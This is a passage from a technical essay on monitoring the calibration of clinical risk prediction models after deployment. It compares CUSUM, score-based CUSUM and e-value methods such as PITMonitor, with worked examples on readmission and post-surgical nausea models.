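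The over-confidence criterion needs no such weights. If the model meets the criterion, each patient's expected contribution is never positive, as in the previous section's test, so the expected total cannot rise, whichever patients the doctors choose. A predictive value is an average over a particular population, so it has to be corrected if the observed patients are a different mix.

Leaving out the weights can also reduce power, because errors under a rarely used treatment then add little to the total. Among the 100 higher-risk patients after the shift, the 30 who go home without an appointment contribute 0.08 each on average. If the model's predictions for patients with appointments are still correct, the other 70 contribute −0.02 each. The total for this group then rises by only 1.0 per 100 patients, compared with 8.0 if nobody had received an appointment. If the hospital scans all 200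 patients together, the 100 lower-risk patients contribute another −2.0 and the total falls. In this case the weighted average would eventually detect the shift, but the over-confidence statistic for all patients would not.

### What the monitor assumes about doctors' decisions

When doctors choose the treatment, the over-confidence criterion still relies on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded covariates, the doctor's choice must not depend on anything else that affects the risk of readmission. Feng and colleagues call this assumption conditional exchangeability, and the hospital cannot verify it from its data.

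For example, suppose the records do not show who lives alone. Among patients with the same x, half live alone and have a risk of 0.3 with an appointment, and the other half have a risk of 0.1. The model correctly predicts 0.2 for the whole group. If doctors book appointments for 90% of those who live alone and 30% of the others, the readmission rate among patients with appointments is

(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25

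The prediction of 0.2 then looks 0.05 too low, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.02, so the statistic rises even though no patient's risk has changed. A change in how doctors make decisions could therefore look like drift.

Assigning treatment at random, with known probabilities, removes this problem. The requirements of each criterion then compare as follows:

| Criterion | Treatment assigned at random | Doctors choose the treatment |
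|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity | Positivity, no unmeasured confounding, and a preliminary period to learn treatment patterns |
| Subgroup predictive values | Positivity | The same |
| No over-confidence | Neither assumption | No unmeasured confounding |

Randomizing care to monitor a model may be hard to justify to patients. Another option is a hold-out set, a group of patients who receive standard care regardless of the model's prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence their own outcomes, gives the readmission model as an example where using a hold-out set is difficult. This difficulty is one reason to monitor the model with data from ordinary care.

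Some distortions remain under any of the three criteria. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model has previously rated as high risk. The rating then helps cause the readmission it predicted, which makes the model look better than it is. Doctors may also consult the model only for difficult cases, and monitoring then provides little information about the others.

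### The simulation

Feng and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated patients. They trained a random forest on 5,000 of them, with treatment assigned at random, and then froze the model. To represent doctors who trust the model, they made treatment depend strongly on the two predicted risks. For example, if the model predicted that an appointment would reduce a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the patient had a 95% chance of getting an appointment. In a randomized version of the study, the same patient had a 73% chance.

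At case 500, the true risks suddenly changed. The twelve settings combined three choices:

- The change affected outcomes either with an appointment or without one.
- It affected all patients, the known subgroup (about 40% of patients), or a different subgroup of about a third of patients that was not on the monitor's list.
- It shifted the affected risks by either 10 or 20 percentage points.

The three criteria allowed a fall of 2 percentage points in the predictive values or an error of 2 points in the predicted risk, so each of these changes violated all of them. The control limits were meant to keep the probability of any false alarm over 4,000 cases at 10%. For the over-confidence criterion, the limits came from simulating outcomes for a model with the largest allowed error and spreading the 10% evenly over time. The monitor processed patients in batches of 50, so each of the 80 checks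 was allotted a false-alarm probability of 0.125%.

Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, monitoring over-confidence was consistently the most powerful. Its advantage tended to be larger when the shift was smaller or affected fewer patients, which is when early detection is hardest. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how widespread the shift was and whether it was confined to the known subgroup.

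Feng and colleagues also ran a naive monitor that tracked average predictive values without adjusting for treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the shift affected every patient, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed is not a good reason to use it, because it would probably have raised alarms even without a shift. The observed positive predictive value had already dropped substantially when the model went into use.

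Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the shift affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the shift affected outcomes without one. Doctors who were free to choose sent more patients home without an appointment, so ordinary care produced more evidence about that option. For the over-confidence criterion, data from randomized treatment and ordinary care gave similar results.

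Feng and colleagues gave the predictive values two advantages in the comparison: more lenient control limits than usual, and the assumption that the hospital knew the treatment probabilities almost exactly. The over-confidence criterion still performed better, which strengthens the result.

In other respects the simulation was an easy test, because every shift moved the true risks towards 0.5 and so made the model over-confident. None of the three criteria is designed to detect shifts away from 0.5, which would tend to improve the predictive values. If a new treatment cut a true risk from 0.2 to 0.1, all three monitors could fail to detect the change, even though the model would overestimate the risk of everyone who received the treatment.

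The distributions that Feng and colleagues used also imply that about 85% of the subgroup missing from the monitor's list belonged to the subgroup on it, so the monitor was already tracking most of these patients. Every shift affected at least about a third of patients, though under only one treatment, so the study does not show how quickly the monitor would detect a problem confined to 2% of patients. The study also did not include offsetting changes like those for types A and B, which are the clearest reason to prefer a strict criterion.

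For the readmission model, Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring over-confidence with data from ordinary care is a reasonable strategy. The hospital could start monitoring without a preliminary period, and doctors' treatment habits could change without invalidating the control limit, as long as there is still no unmeasured confounding. But the hospital might have to recalibrate the model first, because such a strict criterion can also trigger an alarm over errors already present at deployment.

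## Alarms caused by miscalibration already present at deployment

A monitor for strong calibration compares the model with a fixed standard, which the model can already fail to meet when it is deployed. Feng and colleagues warn that a rejection may mean that the model has decayed or that it was "not well-calibrated to begin with". The alarm looks the same in both cases, but there is a change for the quality team to find only if the model has decayed.

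The other two criteria in the comparison are less affected by this ambiguity. A hospital can base its thresholds for predictive values on the model's performance at launch, so the thresholds already account for the model's existing weaknesses. The over-confidence criterion doesn't account for them, because it depends only on the predicted risk, the true risk and the tolerance.

### A correct alarm when nothing has changed

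In statistics, an alarm is false if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that no predicted risk is too extreme by more than δ. Suppose δ is 0.02 and the model gives a group of patients a readmission risk of 0.85:

| True risk at launch | True risk later | Is the null hypothesis true? | What an alarm would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | False |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | Yes | False, although the risk has changed |
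| 0.85 | 0.80 | Not after the change | Correct, and a sign of drift |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | No | Correct, although nothing has changed |

The control limit bounds the chance of an alarm only in the first two rows. It comes from simulating a model with the largest error the tolerance allows, so the bound does not hold when the error is larger. Raising the limit would delay the alarm in the last row, but it would delay the detection of drift just as much.

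An error at launch can also hide drift. If a model predicts a risk of 0.85 and the true risk falls from 0.90 at launch to 0.84 later, the prediction was too moderate at first and is now too extreme by only 0.01. It has therefore met the criterion throughout.

### A five-point error for one patient in ten

Suppose this group makes up 10% of patients, its true risk has been 0.80 since launch, and the hospital runs a CUSUM on the group alone. Each member who is readmitted changes the total by 0.85 − 1 − 0.02 = −0.17, and each member who is not changes it by 0.83. The average change is

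0.8 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.03

After n members of the group, the expected total is 0.03n, and its standard deviation is about 0.4√n. The expected total reaches three standard deviations when 0.03n = 1.2√n, which gives n = 1,600. Since only one patient in ten belongs to the group, reaching that number takes 16,000 patients, or 16 months at a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month.

A correctly set control limit does not prevent this alarm. Suppose the hospital monitors 16,000 patients and uses a constant limit that gives a model at the edge of the tolerance a 10% chance of an alarm. That limit is about 30, but the expected total for the group is 48 by the end, and the chance of an alarm is more than 90%.

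Now suppose the model was right about these patients until the 8,000th discharge, when their true risk fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Before the change, the total tends to fall by 0.02 per member, so the CUSUM keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it climbs by 0.03 per member, as it did with the error present at launch, and reaches the same height at around patient 24,000. In both cases the alarm comes more than a year after launch, when staff may well assume that the model has deteriorated.

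Large calibration errors at deployment are less likely to be mistaken for decay, because they set off an alarm early. *Validation of the PreOperative Score to predict Post-Operative Mortality (POSPOM)* used data from Dutch patients to test a score that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after surgery. The score ranked patients well, but its predicted risks were higher than the death rate in every score group. The line fitted to the calibration plot had a slope of 0.17 and an intercept near zero, which implies a death rate of about 1.7% among patients with a predicted risk of 10%. For such patients, a CUSUM for detecting overestimated risk would pass three standard deviations after about 40 people.

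Small errors in small groups are harder to interpret, and whether they cause an alarm depends on which sets of patients the monitor scans. If a share q of a set has the five-point error and the model is right for the rest, the average contribution is 0.05q − 0.02, which is positive only when q is above 0.4. In a scan of all patients, where q is 0.1, the total falls. But if a set's q rises from 0.3 to 0.5 because more patients with the error are coming to the hospital, its total starts to climb. The alarm then requires both the old error and the new mix of patients, although nobody's true risk has changed.

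Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make a model look miscalibrated at deployment. In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. In a formal study, an expert panel might decide which patients had the outcome, whereas in ordinary care a program might infer it from electronic records. Suppose the model correctly predicts a risk of 0.85, but the program misses 6% of cases. The recorded rate is then about 0.80, so the model appears to overestimate risk by five percentage points from the start of monitoring.

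### What the published simulation measured

The simulation by Feng and colleagues measured how quickly each monitor raised an alarm after the true risks changed at case 500. It did not include a scenario where the model started with a known error and nothing changed afterwards. The appendix adds gradual shifts and a check of the false alarm rate on data whose distribution stays constant, but the null hypothesis can still be false on such data if the model was miscalibrated from the start. The paper does not specify whether the outcomes in this check followed the random forest's own predictions or the formula behind the training data. The check would expose errors the forest already had only if the outcomes followed the formula.

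The forest was almost certainly miscalibrated at deployment. When a patient's true risk is exactly 0.5, any error makes the prediction too extreme, so the criterion requires the forest's prediction to be within 0.02 of the true risk for every such patient. A forest trained on 5,000 patients divided between two treatments is very unlikely to be that accurate. The null hypothesis was therefore probably already false before the shift, but the paper does not report how well calibrated the forest was at deployment.

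The simulation was also too short to show the problem clearly. In the readmission example, the first 500 patients include about 50 members of the group, whose expected total is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2.8. Even after 4,000 patients, the length of the simulation, the expected total is only 12 with a standard deviation of 8.

Errors at launch may have made the monitors seem to detect the shift faster. The simulated shift moved the true risks by 10 or 20 points, regardless of the forest's existing error. Where the forest was already too extreme by three points, a 10-point shift left a gap of 13 points between predicted and true risk. A better test would give the model launch errors of several known sizes, keep the true risks fixed and count the alarms.

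Ebrahim simulated a model that was miscalibrated from the start. Using statistics accumulated from deployment onward, the EDGE test detected an overfitted model, with a calibration slope of 0.8, in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. It rejected calibrated models in about 5% of runs, even after 100,000 patients. This is good evidence that the test can find miscalibration already present at deployment, but it does not show how well the test detects drift.

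### Widening the tolerance

The simplest way to avoid these alarms is to accept larger errors. For the group in the example, the number of patients needed for the total to reach three standard deviations is:

| Tolerance | Five-point error, old or new | New ten-point drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | No expected rise | 6,750 |
| 0.07 | Total tends to fall | 18,750 |

A tolerance of 0.07 prevents most alarms about the error present at deployment, but it also hides any new drift of up to seven percentage points in a group whose risk was predicted correctly at that time. A ten-point drift takes seven times as long to detect.

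The hospital could instead use 0.07 for this group and 0.02 for everyone else. That keeps the monitor sensitive for other patients, but it formally holds the model to a lower standard for this group. If the group consists of, say, older women, the hospital would have to explain why these women should accept less accurate predictions, and the fact that the error already exists would not justify tolerating it.

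### Recalibrating before launch

Feng and colleagues (2023) conclude that a hospital using this criterion needs to check before deployment that the model is strongly calibrated, and should recalibrate it if it is not.

An example in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* shows how much recalibration can help. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. Its scores were far too extreme. The correction they fitted to 10,000 test images turns a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 0.66. When they monitored the raw scores, the CUSUM climbed rapidly, although the images were in random order and nothing about them had changed. They then used 2,500 images to refit the shift and spread of the log odds, and the CUSUM of the corrected scores stayed below its limit for the remaining 7,500.

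A second run excluded birds and aeroplanes from both training and recalibration. The monitor raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images. Birds and aeroplanes then made up half of the stream, and the monitor raised an alarm at image 3,533. Without recalibration, the statistic had been climbing from the start, so an alarm would have been little evidence that new kinds of image had appeared.

This was a favourable case for recalibration because the correction adjusted the same two features of the scores that the CUSUM was designed to check, and it used images from the same source as those in the monitoring phase. The researchers expect that a separate data set may be necessary in practice. A monitor that scans subgroups can still raise an alarm after recalibration, because refitting the shift and spread cannot correct errors that cancel out. For example, half of the patients with a predicted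 risk of 0.85 may have a true risk of 0.80 and the other half 0.90.

Multicalibration could correct the error if its groups separate these patients from the rest. But estimating an event rate of 0.80 to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 members of the group, or 15,000 patients in all, which is nearly as many as the monitor needs to raise the alarm. A hospital with only a few thousand records at launch therefore cannot count on removing an error of this size, and may not be able to measure it well until it has collected more data during monitoring.

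Even with more data, nobody can confirm that the model has become strongly calibrated, and Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration out of reach in practice. A team told to recalibrate until the model is strongly calibrated would therefore not know when to stop.

The CUSUM scans a few sets chosen in advance, so an error already present at deployment tends to push it upwards only if the average error in one of those sets exceeds the tolerance. With three large sets, a hospital can check this before launch with reasonable precision. The check doesn't rule out errors in small groups within the sets, and these can still push the CUSUM upwards if the mix of patients changes. But it is a more useful condition for starting the monitor than strong calibration, which no data could establish.

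### Auditing the model at launch

An audit is a sensible first step before a large recalibration project. Feng and colleagues suggest that their subgroup test can help decide whether methods that need more data are worthwhile. An audit also helps interpret later alarms. If it finds that the model is overconfident for a group, we should expect a later alarm for that group. If it finds no miscalibration, drift becomes a more likely explanation for a later alarm, but how much more likely depends on the audit's power.

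Suppose the auditor already suspects the group in the example and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether its error exceeds 0.02. An audit of 2,000 patients would include 200 members of the group and detect its error of 0.05 only 31% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,000 members, or 10,000 patients, and more if the auditor also had to search for the group.

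Suppose the hospital initially considered an old error and new drift equally likely, the model passes the audit, and an alarm comes a year later. A calibrated model would almost always have passed. Passing therefore makes drift the more likely cause, but only slightly if the audit was small. The probability of an old error falls from 50% to 41% with the audit of 2,000 patients, and to 17% with the audit of 10,000.

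A monitor could go further and use the event rate from the audit as its baseline, so that the known error doesn't trigger alarms. This is in effect a test for change, but the baseline would itself contain an error. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) warns that ignoring such errors has a "profound effect" on control charts. In its example, a CUSUM for normally distributed measurements, they substantially affected the average time until an alarm even with 1,000 baseline observations. For the readmission group, 1,000 members would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.775 to 0.825 around a true risk of 0.80, so the baseline could easily be wrong by more than the tolerance of 0.02.

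### Where the total begins to rise

The CUSUM's best starting point, τ, gives some evidence of when the error began. If τ is close to launch, the natural explanation is that the model was already miscalibrated at deployment. Drift is more plausible if the sum stayed near zero for 10,000 patients and then began to climb.

The estimate of when an error began is rough. In the example, even when the error was present at launch, chance variation puts its estimated start an average of about 90 group members (900 patients overall) after launch. For an error that begins later, the estimate misses the true start by almost 2,000 patients on average. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month could therefore usually tell an error present at launch from drift that began in the tenth month, but not from drift that began in the second.

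A start near launch does not rule out later drift either. If the true risk was 0.80 at launch and fell to 0.75 a year later, the total would climb by 0.03 per member and then by 0.08. The estimated start would still be near launch, and only the steeper climb would reveal the change. Conversely, a later estimated start does not rule out earlier miscalibration. In simulations with a single shift, the monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* accurately estimated when calibration changed. But when drift grew in three stages, its estimate usually fell closest to the most severe stage instead of the first.

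All of this requires storing predictions and outcomes from the first day, which costs little and lets the quality team go back and check. If the hospital starts monitoring in the model's second year, drift during the first year looks the same as an error at launch. Separate EDGE tests for each quarter can also help, since a large standing error should lead to rejections from the first quarter. They would be of little use for the group in the example, because 3,000 patients a quarter would include only 300 members, with an expected total of 9 and a standard deviation of 7.

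### Whether such an alarm counts as false

Feng and colleagues contrast two views of monitoring, and whether an alarm caused by miscalibration already present at deployment is a mistake depends on which view is right. If monitoring is repeated validation, the alarm is a mistake, even though the null hypothesis is false. If monitoring is meant to protect patients from a faulty model, the alarm serves that purpose, though perhaps late.

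The second view is more convincing from the patient's perspective. A patient whose true risk is 0.80 receives a prediction of 0.85 whether the error began last week or two years ago, and any harm from a wrong decision is the same. An older error has also affected more people by the time the alarm comes. A monitor that accepts any stable level of miscalibration would leave these patients misinformed indefinitely.

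But the hospital still has to know whether the error was present at deployment or arose later, because the repairs differ. If the error is old, all 1,600 group members among the 16,000 patients can be used to estimate the correction, and the standard error of their event rate is 0.01. If the team wrongly assumes recent drift and uses only the last 3,000 patients, the standard error rises to 0.023. Mistaking recent drift for an old error is worse. If the group's risk fell from 0.85 to 0.80 halfway through the period, pooling all the records gives an event rate of 0.825, and the correction removes only half of the error.

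*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* advises against automatically recalibrating after every alarm, and proposes first asking whether someone updated the model, whether conditions differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of case have appeared. These are good questions, but they can lead a team to overlook an error that was present at deployment. A hospital changes its staff, software and treatments all the time, so a team that looks hard enough will find some recent change to blame. If the team finds none, staff may conclude that the monitor is unreliable and respond more slowly to the next alarm.

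An uncorrected old error also weakens the monitor. Feng and colleagues use the largest total over all the sets of patients as their statistic, so one set that stays above the limit can hide new drift in the others. Resetting the total only postpones the next alarm over the same error. Keeping a separate total and limit for each set prevents one set from hiding drift in another, provided the limits together control the overall false alarm rate. After an alarm, the team should compare predictions with outcomes for the affected set in the earliest records before looking for a recent cause.

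## Monitors that respond to change and ignore standing miscalibration

A hospital can also build the comparison with early records into the monitor itself, in place of a fixed standard. Such a monitor is meant to raise an alarm only when the relation between predictions and outcomes changes. If patients with a predicted risk of 0.85 have had a true risk of 0.80 since launch, that gap should never set it off. The published designs differ mainly in how they handle the existing error. One estimates it, another removes it before monitoring begins, and a third uses a statistic that a stable error does not affect.

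### Estimating the error at launch

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a "score-based CUSUM", which they revised in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024). It treats the model's initial calibration as a nuisance parameter, a quantity that the test has to estimate but does not judge. In one version, the event rate follows the formula

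logit P(Y = 1) = (a + c) + (b + d) · z

where z is the predicted risk or some function of it. The numbers a and b describe the model's calibration at launch, good or bad. The numbers c and d are zero until something changes, and the null hypothesis is that they stay zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect outcomes for a start period in which the team assumes there is no drift, and use them to estimate a and b.
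2. For each new patient, use the fitted formula to calculate the expected event rate r, then record Y − r and (Y − r) · z. These are the scores for c and d, in the sense used for the subgroup test.
3. Add up each score from every possible starting point to the present. For each starting point, add the absolute values of the two sums, and keep the largest result.
4. Simulate many series of outcomes from the fitted formula, with no change in them, and set the control limit so that only a chosen share of the series ever exceed it. The calculation allows for the error in estimating a and b.
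5. Add the new patient to the data, refit a and b, and return to step 2.

For the readmission group, the start period would give an estimate of about 0.80. Each readmitted patient then adds 0.20 to the sum for c, and each patient who is not readmitted adds −0.80. These contributions average zero if the true risk is 0.80. If the true risk falls to 0.75, they average −0.05 and the sum moves steadily away from zero.

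The sum soon moves more slowly, because step 5 gradually absorbs the new event rate into the baseline. If the change comes after 1,000 members of the group, the next 1,000 move the sum by about 35 instead of 50. If the change comes after only 200, the next 1,000 move the sum by about 18. A change soon after launch is therefore hard to detect. A short start period also makes the control limit less reliable. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the false alarm rate was above its 10% target when the start period was short and approached the target as the period lengthened.

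Comparing the model with its past also helps when doctors' decisions affect outcomes. The method uses only patients who received standard care, so unmeasured confounding could bias a test against a fixed standard. If that bias stays constant over time, it is part of the baseline and cancels out, but the hospital cannot be sure that it is constant. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors changed their habits just as the true risks shifted, and the monitor's power fell by 30%.

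### The nausea model during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then locked it. The next 200 patients formed the start period. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

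The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, after its statistic had started to climb in May. Feng and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm can't show which of these were responsible. A separate Bayesian monitor also raised an alarm in late 2020, but it used data from the same patients, so it adds little independent evidence.

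They then retrained the forest after every 10 patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. This time the monitor raised no alarm. The score for ranking patients also improved, from 0.54 to 0.59 in the 2024 paper and from 0.59 to 0.63 in the 2022 version, although all of these scores are poor.

Feng and colleagues present this as an example of a model that can keep learning while staying reliable. The evidence is weak, because the two versions were tested differently. Because fewer patients were available for monitoring, the start period for the retrained model ran from July 2019 until monitoring began in October 2020. That period included May 2020, when the locked model seems to have gone wrong, so any change that month became part of the baseline. The monitor found no further change after October 2020, but this doesn't show that retraining had kept the model calibrated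 through the first months of the pandemic.

Their simulations support the claim better. After a small shift, retraining often restored the model's calibration before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm, and the alarm rate fell below 50%. After a large shift, the monitor raised an alarm before retraining restored calibration, although retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. Retraining can also cause alarms. With no shift and a target alarm rate of 10%, the monitor raised an alarm in about 10% of runs with a retrained logistic regression but in 19% with retrained boosted trees, because the trees' calibration varied from one update to the next.

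### Recalibrating before monitoring starts

The experiment with pictures of vehicles and animals in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* used a simpler design. The researchers first corrected the model's scores with the formula

corrected odds = shift × (original odds)^scale

and then ran a CUSUM on the corrected predictions. For their neural network, the fitted shift was 0.89 and the fitted scale was 0.17.

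The user chooses a specific error to look for, such as a doubling of the true odds. Each outcome then adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the outcome's probability if the error were present divided by its probability if the corrected prediction p were right. For a doubling of the odds, an event adds ln(2/(1 + p)) and a non-event subtracts ln(1 + p).

When the corrected prediction is 0.2, an event adds 0.51 to the chart's total and a non-event subtracts 0.18, so the total tends to rise only if the true risk is above 0.263. The chart therefore has a tolerance of about six percentage points at this prediction, although the user never sets one directly. At a prediction of 0.5, the tolerance is 8.5 points.

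The chart therefore tests a newly corrected model against a fixed standard. It ignores an old error only if the correction removed it or the remaining error is too small to matter for the chosen chart. The control limits come from simulations that treat the corrected predictions as exactly right, so they don't account for errors in the correction, whereas the score-based CUSUM accounts for errors in its estimated baseline.

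The chart worked well under these conditions. In simulations with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each time point, the chart took an average of 205 to 234 time points to raise an alarm when predictions were calibrated. When the researchers halved or doubled either the odds or the scale, the average fell to between 14 and 43.

In the image experiment, the chart that raised the prompt alarm about birds and aeroplanes was designed to detect predictions that are too extreme, which was the error the researchers expected. Of the three other charts they ran on the same images, the one for doubled odds detected the problem, but the ones for halved odds and for predictions that are not extreme enough missed it. A user who doesn't know which error to expect would have to run all four and allow for the extra false alarms. The researchers also expect slower detection when new kinds of image appear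 only occasionally.

### Ranking outcomes and betting against stability

*When Your Model Stops Working* presents PITMonitor, which needs neither a start period nor a recalibration step. It uses the percentile at which each outcome falls in the model's forecast. A calibrated model's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, but PITMonitor's null hypothesis is only that the percentiles are independent and keep the same distribution over time, whatever that distribution is.

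For a yes/no outcome, statisticians usually draw the percentile at random from the range of the forecast distribution that corresponds to the outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 gets a random percentile between 0.8 and 1 if the event happens, and between 0 and 0.8 if it does not.

The monitor compares each new percentile with all the earlier ones. Suppose the first five are 31, 72, 15, 55 and 90. The newest is the highest, so it ranks 5 out of 5. If nothing has changed, every order of the five is equally likely, so the newest has a one in five chance of each rank. This is true even if the model has been badly miscalibrated from the start. If outcomes begin to exceed the forecasts more often, new patients will tend to have high ranks. Dividing the rank by the number of patients, with a small random adjustment, gives a number between 0 and 1 that is uniformly distributed as long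 as calibration is stable.

PITMonitor uses e-values to measure the evidence against stability. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is the payoff from a bet that costs one unit and is not favourable under that hypothesis. In PITMonitor, the bet is that new ranks will fall where earlier ones have tended to fall. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal bins with counts of 1, 1, 2 and 4 (each count starts at 1). The bet then pays 0.5, 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on which bin the new rank falls in. If ranks are uniform, these payoffs average 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. If high ranks keep coming, the bettor's capital grows.

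The bettor stakes all the capital each time, so the payoffs multiply. The monitor raises an alarm when one unit has grown to 20. Suppose the bettor reaches 20 with probability q and then stops. The average final capital is at least 20q. But bets that are at best fair cannot raise the average capital above the initial one unit, so q is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the hospital looks. The CUSUM limits described so far control false alarms only over a monitoring period of fixed length or at each separate time point.

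Nobody knows when the change will come, so the monitor divides its one unit among bets that start at different times. Half goes to a bet that starts with the first patient, a sixth to one that starts with the second, a twelfth to one that starts with the third, and so on. These shares add up to one. Late bets begin with very little. The one that starts with patient 1,000 has about a millionth of a unit and must grow about 20-million-fold to cause an alarm by itself.

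A long stable history causes two more difficulties. The bins contain many old counts, so the monitor adapts slowly to the new pattern. Meanwhile, patients who arrive after the change join the group with which later patients are compared, so the ranks drift back towards uniformity, and an alarm has to come before the signal fades. *When Your Model Stops Working* suggests fewer bins or an occasional reset.

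### The PITMonitor benchmark

The benchmark uses artificial data with a numerical outcome, not clinical records. A neural network learned from 10,000 examples and was well calibrated when monitoring began. The test consisted of 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 examples before the drift and 2,500 after it. The table gives the share of streams in which three of the detectors found the drift, with the average delay in examples:

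| Drift | PITMonitor | ADWIN | HDDM_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting everything | 96.2%, 77 | 99.1%, 27 | 94.0%, 60 |
| Gradual, affecting everything | 96.2%, 189 | 99.1%, 27 | 94.0%, 168 |
| Local, expanding in three stages | 96.2%, 1,919 | 99.1%, 115 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| False alarms before the drift | 3.8% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

PITMonitor's detection and false alarm rates add up to 100%, so it found the drift in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. Four of the other five detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams, although the author ran all of them with default settings.

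ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of changing length, did better than PITMonitor on every measure. However, PITMonitor guarantees a limit on false alarms over an unlimited period, and it can detect forecasts that become too narrow or too wide without any change in accuracy. ADWIN has no such guarantee, and its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to 2,500 examples of this particular kind. For a hospital that plans to monitor one model for two years, a detector with limits set by simulation may be the better choice.

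The delay of 1,919 examples under local drift is the most important result for anyone concerned about subgroups. If the three stages were equally long, a typical alarm came only in the last one, when the drift had spread furthest. The paper's formula for the growth of the bets helps explain the delay. Once the bins have adapted, the average gain per patient depends on the squares of the deviations from uniform ranks. If a change affects only 10% of patients, the deviations are a tenth as large as if it affected everyone, and the gain is a hundredth as large.

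### The same bets against a fixed standard

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) bet on the percentiles themselves instead of their ranks. Their null hypothesis is that the percentiles are uniform, meaning the forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster who was miscalibrated from the start will therefore eventually fail their test, but should pass PITMonitor's.

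They describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. An ordinary test isn't valid then, because she chose when to test after seeing the data. But if she waits until the end of the year, a bias in the opposite direction may have cancelled the first one. With e-values, she can check every day and reject the model as soon as the capital is large enough. Using e-values sacrifices little statistical power. In simulations with 360 forecasts, they were less sensitive than a standard test to forecasts that were too high or too low, but more sensitive to forecasts that were too wide or too narrow.

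For a yes/no outcome, the bet can be simple. In the readmission group, the predicted risk is 0.85, but the true risk has been 0.80 since launch. A bettor who suspects that the risk is 0.80 multiplies the capital by 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 after each readmission and by 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 after each patient who is not readmitted. If the prediction were right, the average multiplier would be exactly 1. At the true rate, the capital grows by about 0.9% per patient and reaches 20 after about 330 patients. A bettor on ranks would gain nothing on average from the same patients, because the distribution of their percentiles has never changed.

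### Errors that become part of the baseline

If a model has underestimated the risk of older women since launch, a test for change will not detect the error because their event rate already matches the baseline. The longer the error lasts, the more established it becomes in that baseline.

*KAISEN* shows how this can happen even in a tool for auditing fairness. Its monitor tracks the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or no insurance. A CUSUM adds up the amount by which the gap exceeds its average over eight baseline windows plus an allowance of 0.005. If the gap was 0.10 throughout the baseline period, the total tends to rise only when the gap exceeds 0.105. The monitor will detect when a model becomes less fair, but a hospital needs a separate audit to find out whether the model was fair to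 begin with.

An old error can still cause an alarm if the affected patients become more common. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) monitored the share of cancers that a model found, then added more cases from two groups on which the model already performed poorly, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and patients aged 80 or over. The CUSUM soon signalled a lasting drop, although the model had not become worse for either group.

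When pooled, none of the three designs can detect the offsetting shift in which type A's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while type B's falls to 0.1, because the pooled distribution of percentiles stays the same. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) notes that biases under different conditions can cancel out in a pooled chart of ranks, and recommends tracking calibration over time with e-values. Tracking over time helps if the opposite biases occur in different months, but not if they occur together.

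Some monitors are designed to ignore a certain kind of change. The one in *Which Loans, Not How Many* takes each month's number of events as given and checks only which loans they fall on, so a recession that raises the odds of default equally for every borrower does not set it off. This is reasonable if a lender already tracks the overall rate separately.

### Looking for change within subgroups

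The score-based CUSUM can include recorded covariates in its formula alongside the predicted risk. The baseline then has a separate calibration curve for each type of patient, so a change for type A no longer cancels one for type B. Feng and colleagues connect this version with multicalibration. The team must choose the covariates in advance and estimate another quantity from the start period for each term it adds.

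Arnold and colleagues note that an average of e-values is also an e-value, which offers another way to cover several groups. A hospital could run PITMonitor separately in ten groups, give each a tenth of the initial capital, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20. The limit on false alarms still holds as long as patients are independent. To trigger the alarm alone, a group would have to multiply its capital by 200 instead of 20, which takes less than twice as many of its members at a steady rate of growth. When a change affects only one patient in ten, this is a much smaller loss than the hundredfold loss from pooling.

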